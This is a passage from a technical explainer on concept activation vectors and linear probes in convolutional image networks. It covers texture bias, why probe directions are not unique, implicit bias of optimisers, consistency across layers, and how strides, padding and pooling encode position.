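A bigger problem is that the method itself forces regions in earlier layers to be smaller. It starts at the last layer and divides the image into a few regions, then uses the activations one layer down to divide each of those regions further, and continues this way to the first layer. Every region in an early layer is therefore a piece of a region in a later one.

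If the method cut every region in two at each step, the average sizes from the last layer to the first would be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The figures for ResNet-50 are 47.9%, 23.9%, 11.9% and 4.2%. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in later layers is "expected by design" and present it as a check that the method works. The table therefore provides almost no evidence that receptive fields limit concept size. Dividing each layer separately would be a fairer test of how large its concepts are.

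### Texture in place of objects

A more informative test would keep the network deep and its receptive field small. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, so that each location in the last feature map depends on only a small patch of the image. The network then averages the evidence for each class over all patches, regardless of their position. Its class scores are therefore sums of local scores, like those of a pooled probe.

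A network limited to patches 33 pixels wide had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With patches 17 pixels wide, the network did about as well as AlexNet. Most ImageNet objects are much larger than this, so the networks must have relied on details such as fur, feathers or a characteristic small part. A network can therefore detect an object much larger than its receptive field, and a probe should be able to as well.

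A probe limited to small patches can't check an object's overall shape. Konz and colleagues found a hint of this in their snake probes when they estimated which of the network's training images contributed most to a probe's answers. These were images with textures common in snakes for an early layer, and pictures of whole snakes for deeper layers.

Even with a large receptive field, a network may rely on texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. They trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to identify one of 16 shapes or one of 16 textures, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The last two columns show how often the network's own answer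 matched the shape or the texture:

| Network | Probe accuracy: shape | Probe accuracy: texture | Network's answer: shape | Network's answer: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

The last convolutional layers contained plenty of information about shape, but the networks classified images by texture much more often than by shape. In ResNet-50, probe accuracy on shape fell after the final average pooling, which discards the spatial layout of the feature map.

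Hermann and colleagues attribute the preference for texture mainly to the training data. The same two designs easily learned to classify by shape when trained to do so. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the ordinary training images, and cropping them less severely, raised ResNet-50's share of shape-based answers from 19.5% to 55.2%, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Training three times as long on the changed images raised it to 62.2%. The network's design, and so its nominal receptive field, was the same in all three cases.

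A location probe for "elephant" could therefore score well in almost any layer by detecting wrinkled grey skin. We could find this out by testing it on images like the elephant-skinned knife. If it marks the knife, it has learned to detect the skin rather than the animal. We couldn't tell this from its accuracy on ordinary photographs or the size of its receptive field.

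## Do the training data determine a single concept direction?

A layer may have more than one direction for "striped", although researchers who speak of "the direction" assume that there is only one. Many vectors may fit the same training images equally well, and different training images may produce different vectors. The network may also represent the concept in several ways, so that no single vector describes it. A better method of fitting can break ties between vectors, and more images can make repeated fits agree, but neither helps if the network itself uses several directions.

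### Many vectors can separate the same images

Suppose a layer has two channels, and the training data are one concept image with activations (1, 0) and one other image with activations (−1, 0). Every weight vector of the form (1, t), with b = 0, gives these images scores of 1 and −1 and so classifies both correctly. This includes (1, 5) and (1, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92.

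The margin of a probe is the distance from its dividing line to the nearest image, which here is 1/√(1 + t²). It is 1 for t = 0 and only 0.2 for t = 5 or t = −5. The direction (1, 0) has a larger margin than any other, so a support vector machine chooses it. With more images, the support vector machine's weight vector is parallel to the shortest line between the smallest convex shapes around the two groups of activations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses this fact. Several lines may be equally short, but they all have the same direction.

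Real layers allow many more ties. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found perfect separation for all their concepts in a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. This was almost inevitable, because a hyperplane in a space with 99 or more dimensions can split 100 points in any way unless the points line up in a special pattern. The probes would have separated the training images just as perfectly with shuffled labels. On new images, the probes' average accuracy was 81%.

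If a whole-map probe has 100,352 weights and is trained on 100 images, its vector can change in at least 100,252 independent directions without changing any training score. Even in two or three dimensions, classification accuracy only weakly constrains the vector's direction. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated fitted vectors in small examples and found that the classification loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles.

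### The training method breaks the tie

Plain logistic regression has no best solution when the images are separable. An image with a score of size s on the correct side of the line has a loss of log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Doubling v and b doubles every s and so lowers every image's loss, and repeated doubling brings the total ever closer to zero without reaching it. In the example, (1, 0) has a loss of 0.31 per image and (10, 0) has a loss of 0.00005. But (1, 5) has the same loss as (1, 0), and (10, 50) has the same loss as (10, 0), so a low loss doesn't determine the direction.

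Gradient descent still tends towards one direction. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that for logistic regression without the constant b, this is the maximum-margin direction. At each step, every image pulls on v with strength 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is its score, so an image with a score of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10. As v grows, the scores and this imbalance grow with it, until only the images nearest the dividing surface, which determine the maximum margin, have much influence.

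Convergence can be very slow, however. In the two-image example, suppose training starts at v = (0, 5) and takes steps of size 1. The second weight never changes, because both images have a zero in that channel, so v can turn towards (1, 0) only as its first weight grows. It is still 45° away after about 150 steps and 27° away after 22,000. Getting within 6° would take more than 10²⁰ steps. In practice, the vector can therefore depend on where training started and when it stopped.

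The concept direction can also depend on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so all weights move at similar speeds. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends towards a maximum-margin solution that limits the largest single weight instead of the vector's length. If the concept image has activations (10, 1) and the other image has (−10, −1), gradient descent from zero moves along (10, 1), but Adam moves along (1, 1), which is 39° away and gives the weak second channel as much weight as the strong first one.

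That proof leaves out ε, a small constant that Adam adds when it divides by the gradient's size (10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch library). Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that Adam heads for its own maximum-margin direction while the gradients are much larger than ε. Once they are much smaller than ε, its steps resemble those of gradient descent and v slowly turns towards the usual maximum-margin direction. The number of steps needed to turn v by a fixed amount grows as a power of 1/ε if the step size shrinks slowly, and exponentially if it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. Most people training a probe will probably stop long before v has turned that far.

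Both results assume that every step uses all the images. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one image at a time, it can reach the usual maximum margin on some specially constructed datasets, but in general the outcome depends on the data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that, in practice, probes trained with Adam had a noticeably different distribution of weights from those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

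### What a penalty and a support vector machine fix

The standard remedy is to add a penalty on long vectors, so that training minimises

average loss + (λ/2) · ‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and λ is a positive number. This sum has exactly one best v, of finite length. In the two-image example with λ = 0.1, it is about (1.6, 0), and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

The direction now depends on the penalty strength λ. A very weak penalty gives nearly the maximum-margin direction. A very strong one keeps v so short that every image has equal influence on its direction. If both groups contain the same number of images, v then points along the difference between the groups' average activations. Intermediate values of λ give directions between these two. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose not to use a penalty because it amounts to assuming a particular distribution of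 weights, and the true distribution is unknown.

This problem is less likely with location probes. They usually have more training locations than weights, and locations at the edge of an object contain some of the background, so perfect separation is unlikely. Ordinary logistic regression then has a finite best solution even without a penalty, and that solution is unique if no channel is a linear combination of the others. Net2Vec's original loss doesn't have this guarantee because it isn't convex.

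A support vector machine includes a penalty, so it also has one best vector for a given set of images and settings. That vector changes with the images, but it depends only on those near the boundary, called support vectors. Removing any other image leaves it unchanged. For each of 40 concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained support vector machines on 50 concept images and 50 random ones, redrawing the random images 30 times. In ResNet-50, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random images were support vectors. The lowest figures among seven networks were 52% for concept images and 79% for random ones. Replacing the random images therefore replaces most of the support vectors that determine the direction.

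The original TCAV software may not find the same direction each time it is run on the same images, because it trains its support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the images in random order and stops after a limited number of steps. A support vector machine is a reasonable way to choose a direction for one dataset, but there is no reason to expect another dataset to produce the same direction.

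### Do repeated fits agree?

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the vector changes when only the random images change. They repeatedly drew N random images and fitted a vector, using the same concept images each time. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries.

For logistic regression with a penalty, they proved that this variance falls in proportion to 1/N when N is large. Ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance, so the vector's typical distance from its average shrinks by a factor of about three. The proof requires that:

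- the random images' activations surround the average of the concept images, with some lying in every direction from it;
- the constant b falls at a steady rate that compensates for the growing number of random images;
- the vector settles on a fixed limit as N grows;
- extreme activations are rare enough, which is always true if the activations have an upper limit.

The theorem assumes that the fitted vector converges to a single direction and derives how quickly it does so. It doesn't prove that such a direction exists. The limit is also specific to one set of concept images.

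In the experiments, N ranged from 10 to 300. At each value, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 vectors and measured their variance, then repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, and also tested networks for tables, text, and images combined with text. They summarised the results with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however many random images one adds. The values below come from those curves for the second and third of ResNet-50's four main stages:

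| Method | Stage 2, N = 10 | Stage 2, N = 300 | Stage 3, N = 10 | Stage 3, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Support vector machine loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/N, it would be 30 times smaller at N = 300 than at N = 10. The difference of means, for which the 1/N rule is exact at any N, comes close to this. For logistic regression, the variance falls about sevenfold. For the support vector machine loss, it falls by less than half, because b is about 0.5 in both stages.

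Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for all the methods. For the support vector machine loss, it seems to fall more slowly, possibly because of randomness in the training procedure itself. They found that the random starting point had almost no effect, but they tested this only for logistic regression on a table of census data.

TCAV scores are another exception. Their variance falls at first but often levels off, even while the vector keeps getting steadier. The score counts how many images have S > 0, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of S for an image where S is very close to zero. Averaging over several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. The researchers therefore recommend many runs with a modest N for a stable TCAV score, and one run with as many random images as possible for a stable vector.

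More concept images also made the vector more stable, but a stable vector can still represent the wrong concept. If every example of "striped" is a picture of a shirt, the vector will consistently represent a mixture of stripes and shirts. The vector also depends on the kind of negative images, not just their number. On skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for medical features had accuracies of only 50–65% when the negatives were random images, and 60–75% when experts had labelled the negatives as lacking the feature. They concluded that the choice of negatives can substantially change what a vector means.

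### The difference of means

The difference of means is quick to compute and stable, but it is a different kind of vector from a classifier's weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that the difference of means is usually the better estimate of a concept's direction.

Suppose the first of two channels responds to stripes and to brightness, and the second responds only to brightness. Take two striped images, one dark and one bright, and two plain images:

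| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped, dark | 2 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 4 | 3 |
| Plain, dark | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, bright | 3 | 3 |

The striped images average (3, 2) and the plain ones (2, 2), so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly how the activations change when we add stripes to a plain image. But the first channel alone can't separate the groups, because the bright plain image scores higher than the dark striped one. The maximum-margin classifier uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the brightness and gives both striped images a score of 1 and both plain ones a score of 0. The noise shared by the two channels tilts the classifier's weights by 45° but doesn't affect the difference of means.

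The classifier's weights, (1, −1), are the right vector for detecting stripes, but we need the difference of means, (1, 0), to measure how stripes affect the network's output. Adding (1, −1) to an image's activations also has the effect of darkening the image. If the later layers ignore stripes and calculate the class score from the second channel alone, S is correctly zero with the difference of means, but negative for every image with the classifier's weights. The resulting TCAV score of 0 wrongly suggests that stripes count against the class.

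Pahde and colleagues obtain their vector, the *Pattern-CAV*, by reversing the regression. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas they predict each activation from the label t:

v = cov(z, t) / var(t)

Here cov(z, t) contains the covariance of each activation with the label, and var(t) is the variance of the label. When t has only two values, v points along the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Multiplying a channel by a constant greater than 1 multiplies its entry in v by the same constant but shrinks its weight in a logistic regression.

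To test this on real networks, they needed concepts with a known direction. They added timestamps to some skin lesion images, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds whose parts they could swap. They took the difference between the activations for the same picture with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the Pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's weights were, although the weights separated the images better.

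The first result is not very surprising, because the average difference between such pairs is what a difference of means estimates when the concept is unrelated to everything else in the picture. The researchers' tests of practical uses are more informative. In one, they retrained networks to stop relying on the timestamp, using each vector as the direction to suppress. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp area fell from 62% to 26% with the Pattern-CAV, and to between 54% and 60% with the weights of four kinds of classifier. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, however, every method lowered the share by three percentage points or less.

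The difference of means can't remove a real correlation between the concept and something else. If both striped images in the example had been bright, with activations (4, 3), the difference would have been (2, 1), which includes brightness. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier weights for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave very similar vectors. This may be because of how support vector machines work with few images. Their weight vector is always a multiple of the difference between two weighted averages, one for each group of images, in which only support vectors have weights above zero. If nearly all images are support vectors and have similar weights, the weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. With more images, a classifier can better learn which noise to cancel, so the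 two directions may differ more.

### Directions in different layers

A vector from one layer can't simply be copied to another, because layers often have different numbers of activations. A looser requirement is that vectors for the same concept in two layers have the same effect. Nicolson and colleagues made this precise. Let f be the part of the network that calculates the later layer's activations from those of the earlier layer, z₁. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input image,

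f(z₁ + v₁) = f(z₁) + v₂

So adding v₁ in the earlier layer must always change the later layer by exactly v₂. A single ReLU can prevent this. Let f(z) = max(0, z) and v₁ = 1. Adding v₁ raises the output from 2 to 3 for an image with z = 2 but leaves it at 0 for an image with z = −3, so v₂ would have to equal both 1 and 0.

Assuming f is continuous and differentiable, Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors exist only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of v₁. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form.

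The researchers also measured the inconsistency for "striped" in a late part of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, as the distance between the two sides of the equation. This distance was smaller for the ordinary concept vectors than for random vectors, so the directions in the two layers are related. When the researchers searched directly for the v₂ that minimizes the distance, it was smaller still but remained above zero.

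Almost any network would fail a test of exact agreement between layers for every image. For users, it matters more whether different layers lead to different conclusions. Probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every ResNet-50 layer tested. In one late layer, TCAV indicated that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but in earlier layers it showed no such effect. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on one class in the third layer and a negative influence on the same class in the fourth.

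Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistently layers agree on whether a concept favours a class. Their score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. Across 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50, it averaged 0.87. It was 0.5 or lower in 14% of cases, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest, and 0 in only 2%. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors from different layers capture different components of a concept, and recommend testing several layers. It is therefore safer to speak of the direction of "striped" in a particular layer than in the network as a whole.

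### One vector per image

A concept may lack a single direction even within one layer. Walker points out that few people test the assumption behind concept vectors, which is that a single vector can capture most of a concept's meaning. Mikriukov and colleagues examined this assumption by training a separate location probe on every image. Each probe learns to separate the concept from the background in one image, and its weights are that image's *local concept embedding*. If the network represents "car" in only one way, these vectors should form one tight group.

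The researchers applied this to six networks, including EfficientNet and the object detector YOLOv5, and used up to 20 concepts from each of two large photo collections. They grouped the vectors by repeatedly merging the most similar ones into larger clusters. The vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In DETR, a detector that combines convolutional layers with a transformer, different concepts also overlapped. Some vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" lay in the same region, and one cluster mixed bicycles with motorcycles.

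On this view, an ordinary Net2Vec vector is an average over several kinds of car. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that training on as few as 50 to 100 images is enough to hide the smaller groups. An engineer who checks only the average vector could miss that a pedestrian detector treats distant people differently from near ones.

The clusters are weaker evidence about the network than they look. A late layer may have only 7×7 locations and several hundred channels, so a probe trained on one image has far more weights than examples. Many vectors would then outline the same car equally well. The researchers enlarged the map to 100×100, but this adds no independent examples. A linear probe can overfit when its weights outnumber the original locations, although the researchers argue that it is too simple to do so.

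The probes' initial weights also mattered, partly because the researchers used Net2Vec's non-convex loss. In one YOLOv5 layer, 73% of the probes failed to mark any part of the object when all the weights started at 1, compared with 22% when they started at 0. The researchers chose 0, which also worked well in most other layers.

Each vector also depends on the background. A probe that separates a cat from a sofa needs different weights from one that separates a cat from a dog. Mikriukov and colleagues see this as useful for finding similar scenes, but it makes the clusters harder to interpret. Distant cars usually have more road and sky around them than near ones, so the vectors for distant and near cars could differ even if the network represented all cars in the same way.

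Schwalbe's earlier comparison of body parts avoids some of these problems because she trained each probe on many images. She found similar directions for near and distant people, which suggests that one vector can be a fair approximation for all sizes.

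## Should a concept direction depend on position in the image?

A whole-map probe on the last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each of 49 locations, so it can use 49 different directions for "wheel". Location probes and pooled probes use one direction everywhere. For most objects a single direction is the better starting point, because a wheel is the same thing in any part of a photograph. But some concepts are specific to one part of the image, and convolutional networks store more information about position than their design suggests.

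### Equivariance and invariance

Let T stand for moving everything in an image x by some distance, and let f be anything we calculate from the image. If the output moves along with the image, f is *equivariant*. If the output stays the same, f is *invariant*:

equivariance: f(Tx) = T f(x)

invariance: f(Tx) = f(x)

Suppose a location probe for "wheel" scores five neighbouring locations 0, 3, 1, 0 and 0. If the wheel moves one location to the right, the scores become 0, 0, 3, 1 and 0. The map of scores is equivariant because it moves with the wheel. The sum is still 4, so it is invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that the sum is invariant whenever the layer is perfectly equivariant, because moving a set of numbers doesn't change their total.

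People often confuse translation equivariance with translation invariance. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, think this confusion is one reason for the common belief that convolutional networks automatically recognise an object anywhere in the image. Convolution alone gives at most equivariance, and a later operation has to discard the position to make the network invariant.

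### From the whole-map probe to the pooled probe

The score of a whole-map probe is

s = b + Σ_c Σ_h Σ_w v(c,h,w) · z(c,h,w)

where c is the channel and h and w are the row and column. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tie the weights together by requiring v(c,h,w) = α(c), so that each channel has the same weight at every location. We can then move α(c) in front of the sums over rows and columns:

s = b + Σ_c α(c) · s(c), with s(c) = Σ_h Σ_w z(c,h,w)

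This is a pooled probe, since s(c) is simply channel c summed over all locations. Take a 2×2 map with two channels and weights α = (2, −1):

| Location | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 2 × channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 5 |

We get 5 whether we add the four scores in the last column or first sum each channel and then calculate 2×4 − 3. Swapping the contents of two locations changes neither result. The untied probe would have eight weights here instead of two, and a swap could change its score.

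The last column is also what a location probe with the same weights would calculate, so the two probes differ only in their training.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that, for the difference of means, averaging an existing whole-map vector over the locations gives the same direction as pooling the activations first. There is therefore no need to train a new probe. This shortcut doesn't work in general for a classifier, because training it with weights tied across locations would have produced different weights.

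### Average or maximum

Using each channel's average instead of its sum divides every input by the number of locations. The probe can compensate with larger weights, so the direction stays the same. (With a penalty on long vectors, the change of scale also changes how strongly the penalty acts, so the direction can shift a little.)

Maximum pooling behaves differently when the object grows. Suppose a channel on a 7×7 map is 1 wherever there is a wheel and 0 elsewhere, and compare this with an image that has no wheel but gives a faint response everywhere:

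| Image | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel covering 1 location | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Wheel covering 9 locations | 9 | 0.18 | 1 |
| No wheel, response of 0.1 everywhere | 4.9 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the maximum separates both wheels from the empty image, but no threshold on the sum or the average does. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect maximum pooling to make a probe insensitive to both position and size, but they didn't test this. In the breast tissue regressions of Graziani and colleagues, maximum pooling did slightly better than averaging in the late layer.

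The maximum has drawbacks too. A single stray activation can produce a high value, and the maxima of different channels can come from different places, so the probe may combine a round shape in one corner with black rubber in another. For a concept that depends on quantity, such as a crowd, the sum is more informative.

There is no settled practice. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compare methods for stopping classifiers from relying on misleading cues, some of which use concept vectors. They treat the choice between average and maximum pooling as a setting to tune for each experiment. The earlier work they follow gave no reason for pooling, but Delzer and Bender suggest that it reduces noise, memory use and computing time.

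### For and against tied weights

If all the wheels in a small training set are in the lower half of the picture, a whole-map probe gets no examples of wheels for its weights in the upper half. Those weights will pick up anything else there that separates the two sets of images, such as a strip of sky above the road. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue more generally that such a probe needs more examples to cover every position, and that its extra weights give it more chances to learn accidental cues. Tying the weights across positions removes most of the directions that fit the training images. In their experiments, it also slightly improved most measures of concept alignment.

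The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple demonstration with a whole network instead of a probe. A small convolutional network with maximum pooling at the end was trained to tell a plus sign from a circle in images 16 pixels wide. The shapes appeared only near the centre during training, but the network was still 100% accurate when they appeared in the corners.

Tied weights are a poor fit for concepts that include a position. For example, many photographs of skin lesions have black corners because they are taken through a circular opening. A pooled probe for "dark corners" adds up evidence of darkness from the whole image, so it might give a similar score to an image with a large dark lesion in the middle. A whole-map probe can put weight on the corners alone.

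The network may also treat positions differently even when the concept doesn't depend on position. In photographs, the sky is usually at the top and sofas are usually at the bottom, so a network could learn different features for different parts of the image. A probe that used one direction for every position would then hide this difference. Nicolson and colleagues developed a way to look for such position dependence.

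### Concept vectors for the left and the right

*Explaining Explainability* defines a concept vector as *spatially dependent* if every image with the concept in one place scores higher than every image with it in another. Producing such vectors on purpose required images in which the position of everything was controlled, so the paper introduces a synthetic dataset called Elements.

An Elements image is 256 pixels wide and shows four objects, each 48 to 80 pixels across. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spotted and striped). Each combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several classes. Another version adds classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". A network can only do well on those classes if it encodes where the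 objects are.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks on these classes and then fitted whole-map probes. For "striped", the positive images contained four striped objects with random shapes and colours, and the negatives were random images from the dataset. For "striped left" and "striped right", the striped objects appeared only in the named half of the image. The researchers couldn't control where stripes appeared in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped pictures.

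To see which parts of the image a vector relies on, they put its weights back into the shape of the activation map and calculated the length of the vector at each location:

N(h,w) = √( Σ_c v(c,h,w)² )

They call these lengths the *spatial norms*. A location with the weights (3, −3) has a spatial norm of about 4.2. Its weights average 0, but it can still have a large effect. With a gradient of (1, −1), it would add 6 to the derivative S that TCAV uses. A location with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to S, whatever the gradient is.

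With unrestricted images, the spatial norms averaged over 30 vectors were about the same everywhere. With restricted images, they were high roughly where the concept had appeared and close to zero in some other regions. A concept vector can therefore represent "striped on the left" rather than just "striped".

The pattern for unrestricted images is even only when averaged over many vectors. Nicolson and colleagues show in a footnote and an appendix that each single vector for "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the set of negative images. TCAV averages its scores over many vectors, which should also reduce the effect of these uneven patterns, but a researcher who uses a single vector gets whatever preference for certain positions its training images produced.

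The concept direction can differ between locations even when the weights have equal norms. For example, the weights (1, 0) at one location and (0, 1) at another both have length 1 but depend on different channels.

### Testing a network for translation invariance

Vectors for different positions can show whether the network's response to a concept depends on where the concept is. Write v_hw for the part of the concept vector at one location and g_hw for the gradient of the class score there. Then

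S = Σ_h Σ_w v_hw · g_hw

A vector for "striped left" has most of its weight on the left, so S mainly reflects how the later layers use the left side of the map. For example, if a map has one channel and two locations, and the class score has the gradient (0.6, −0.1), the left vector (1, 0) gives S = 0.6 and the right vector (0, 1) gives S = −0.1. An ordinary vector with equal weights, (0.7, 0.7), gives S = 0.35, which hides the difference between the two locations. If the later layers treated both locations alike, the left and right vectors would give the same S.

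For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues found high TCAV scores for "striped", "triangle", "striped left" and "triangle left". The scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. The network is therefore not translation invariant for these two concepts and this class, which is correct because the researchers defined the class by position.

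The test applies to one concept and one class at a time, so it is more specific than shifting whole images and checking whether the network's answer changes. It is better at detecting a dependence on position than at ruling one out, because TCAV counts only the sign of S. A network that responds strongly to stripes on the left and very weakly to stripes on the right could get the same score for both sides.

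For some ImageNet classes, including "anemone fish", the "middle" and "edges" versions of a concept fall on opposite sides of the random baseline. These results are harder to interpret, because a large grey area changes more about a photograph than where the stripes are. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on the Elements classes that depend on position. Its scores varied by position too, though much less than those of a ResNet-50.

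### Dark corners and borders in skin images

Nicolson and colleagues then applied the spatial norms to a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned to detect melanoma, using 70 example images per concept. For all the medical concepts, the norms were highest in the centre, where the lesion always is. In earlier layers, "dark corners" had high norms in the corners. "Dark borders" (black rectangles along the edge of the picture) had high norms only at the top.

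The researchers suspected that most of their examples had the black area at the top, so they retrained the vectors on randomly flipped images. The new vectors were more accurate, and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers. But the norms for "dark borders" hardly changed and were still highest at the top. The researchers concluded that the network itself represents dark borders asymmetrically. If so, balanced training images don't guarantee a balanced vector, and a probe with tied weights would not have shown the asymmetry.

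The vectors for dark corners and dark borders were less accurate and had less distinct spatial norms in later layers. A position-dependent probe may therefore work better in an earlier layer, even though most concepts are easier to detect in later ones.

### Strides

A probe that uses the same weights at every position gives a shifted image the same score only if the activation map moves exactly with the image, and strides can prevent this.

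Azulay and Weiss give the example of a channel that responds only when a part of an object is exactly in the centre of its receptive field. If the layer computes its output at every pixel, the response moves with the part, and the sum of the responses over the image stays the same. With a stride of 2, the layer computes outputs only at even pixels, so the sum is 1 when the part is centred on an even pixel and 0 when it is centred on an odd one.

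A channel that responds more broadly avoids this problem. Suppose its response is 1 at the centre of the part and 0.5 one pixel to either side. The layer records a single 1 if the part is on an even pixel and 0.5 twice if it is on an odd pixel, so the sum is 1 either way. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum does not depend on position whenever the recorded values are enough to reconstruct the ones in between, which requires the response to vary smoothly. Their result does not cover the maximum, which in this example still drops from 1 to 0.5.

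In real networks, the strides of successive layers multiply. The image classifier InceptionResNetV2 reduces the resolution by a factor of 60 in each dimension, so exact invariance should hold for only one in 3,600 shifts. For some networks and image placements, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted class in almost 30% of cases. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of three fixed networks. A one-pixel shift changed these classifiers' predictions less than 5% of the time in early layers, and more often in deeper ones. Concept probes usually work best in late layers, which this problem affects most.

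*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) replaces the dense layers at the end of convolutional networks with average pooling over the whole feature map. This made the networks more robust to shifts and removed 98% of their trainable weights, but some sensitivity remained, which the paper also attributes to coarse sampling in the pooling layers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) add in *Alias-Free ViT* that non-linear layers contribute too, and that ordinary vision transformers are even more sensitive to small shifts than convolutional networks.

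### Padding

A layer can also encode position using the edge of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same picture in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a black image. A network with one 5×5 kernel, zero padding, ReLU and global maximum pooling learned to distinguish the two positions perfectly.

Suppose a kernel copies each pixel in a single row to the position on its left. If the only bright pixel is at the right end, the response appears one position further in, and the maximum is 1. If the bright pixel is at the left end, the response would fall outside the map, so the maximum is 0. The max-pooled value therefore shows which end the pixel was at.

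A single small kernel can detect position only at the very edge of the image, but a deep network can detect it as far from the edge as its receptive field reaches. Kayhan and van Gemert added black borders of increasing width around the image and tested how far from the edge a network could still tell two positions apart. BagNet-33, which has a receptive field of 33 pixels, failed far from the edge. ResNet-18 still succeeded 128 pixels away, and no pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Networks trained from scratch on this task succeeded furthest from the edge. Networks already trained on ImageNet, with their convolutional weights fixed, succeeded further from the edge than ones with random weights, so ordinary training seems to produce some features that depend on position.

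### Position information after pooling

The ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested on Elements averages each channel across the feature map just before its final layer, so it can distinguish left from right only if some channels respond differently on the two sides. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested directly whether channels can encode position.

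They placed a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of a black grid and trained networks to name the cell. Their first design, GAPNet, is a ResNet-18 without its final dense layer. The last convolution has one channel per cell, and the average of each channel is the score for that cell. The second design, PermuteNet, keeps the final dense layer but shuffles the channel averages at random before they reach it. The researchers also trained both designs to name the object in the picture. With zero padding, the accuracies were:

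| Task | Network | 3×3 grid | 5×5 grid | 7×7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cell | GAPNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the cell | PermuteNet | 78.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Name the object | GAPNet | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Name the object | PermuteNet | 73.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

GAPNet's perfect scores show that average pooling doesn't have to remove position. GAPNet also scored 100% with two other kinds of padding, so the effect doesn't depend on adding zeros at the edge.

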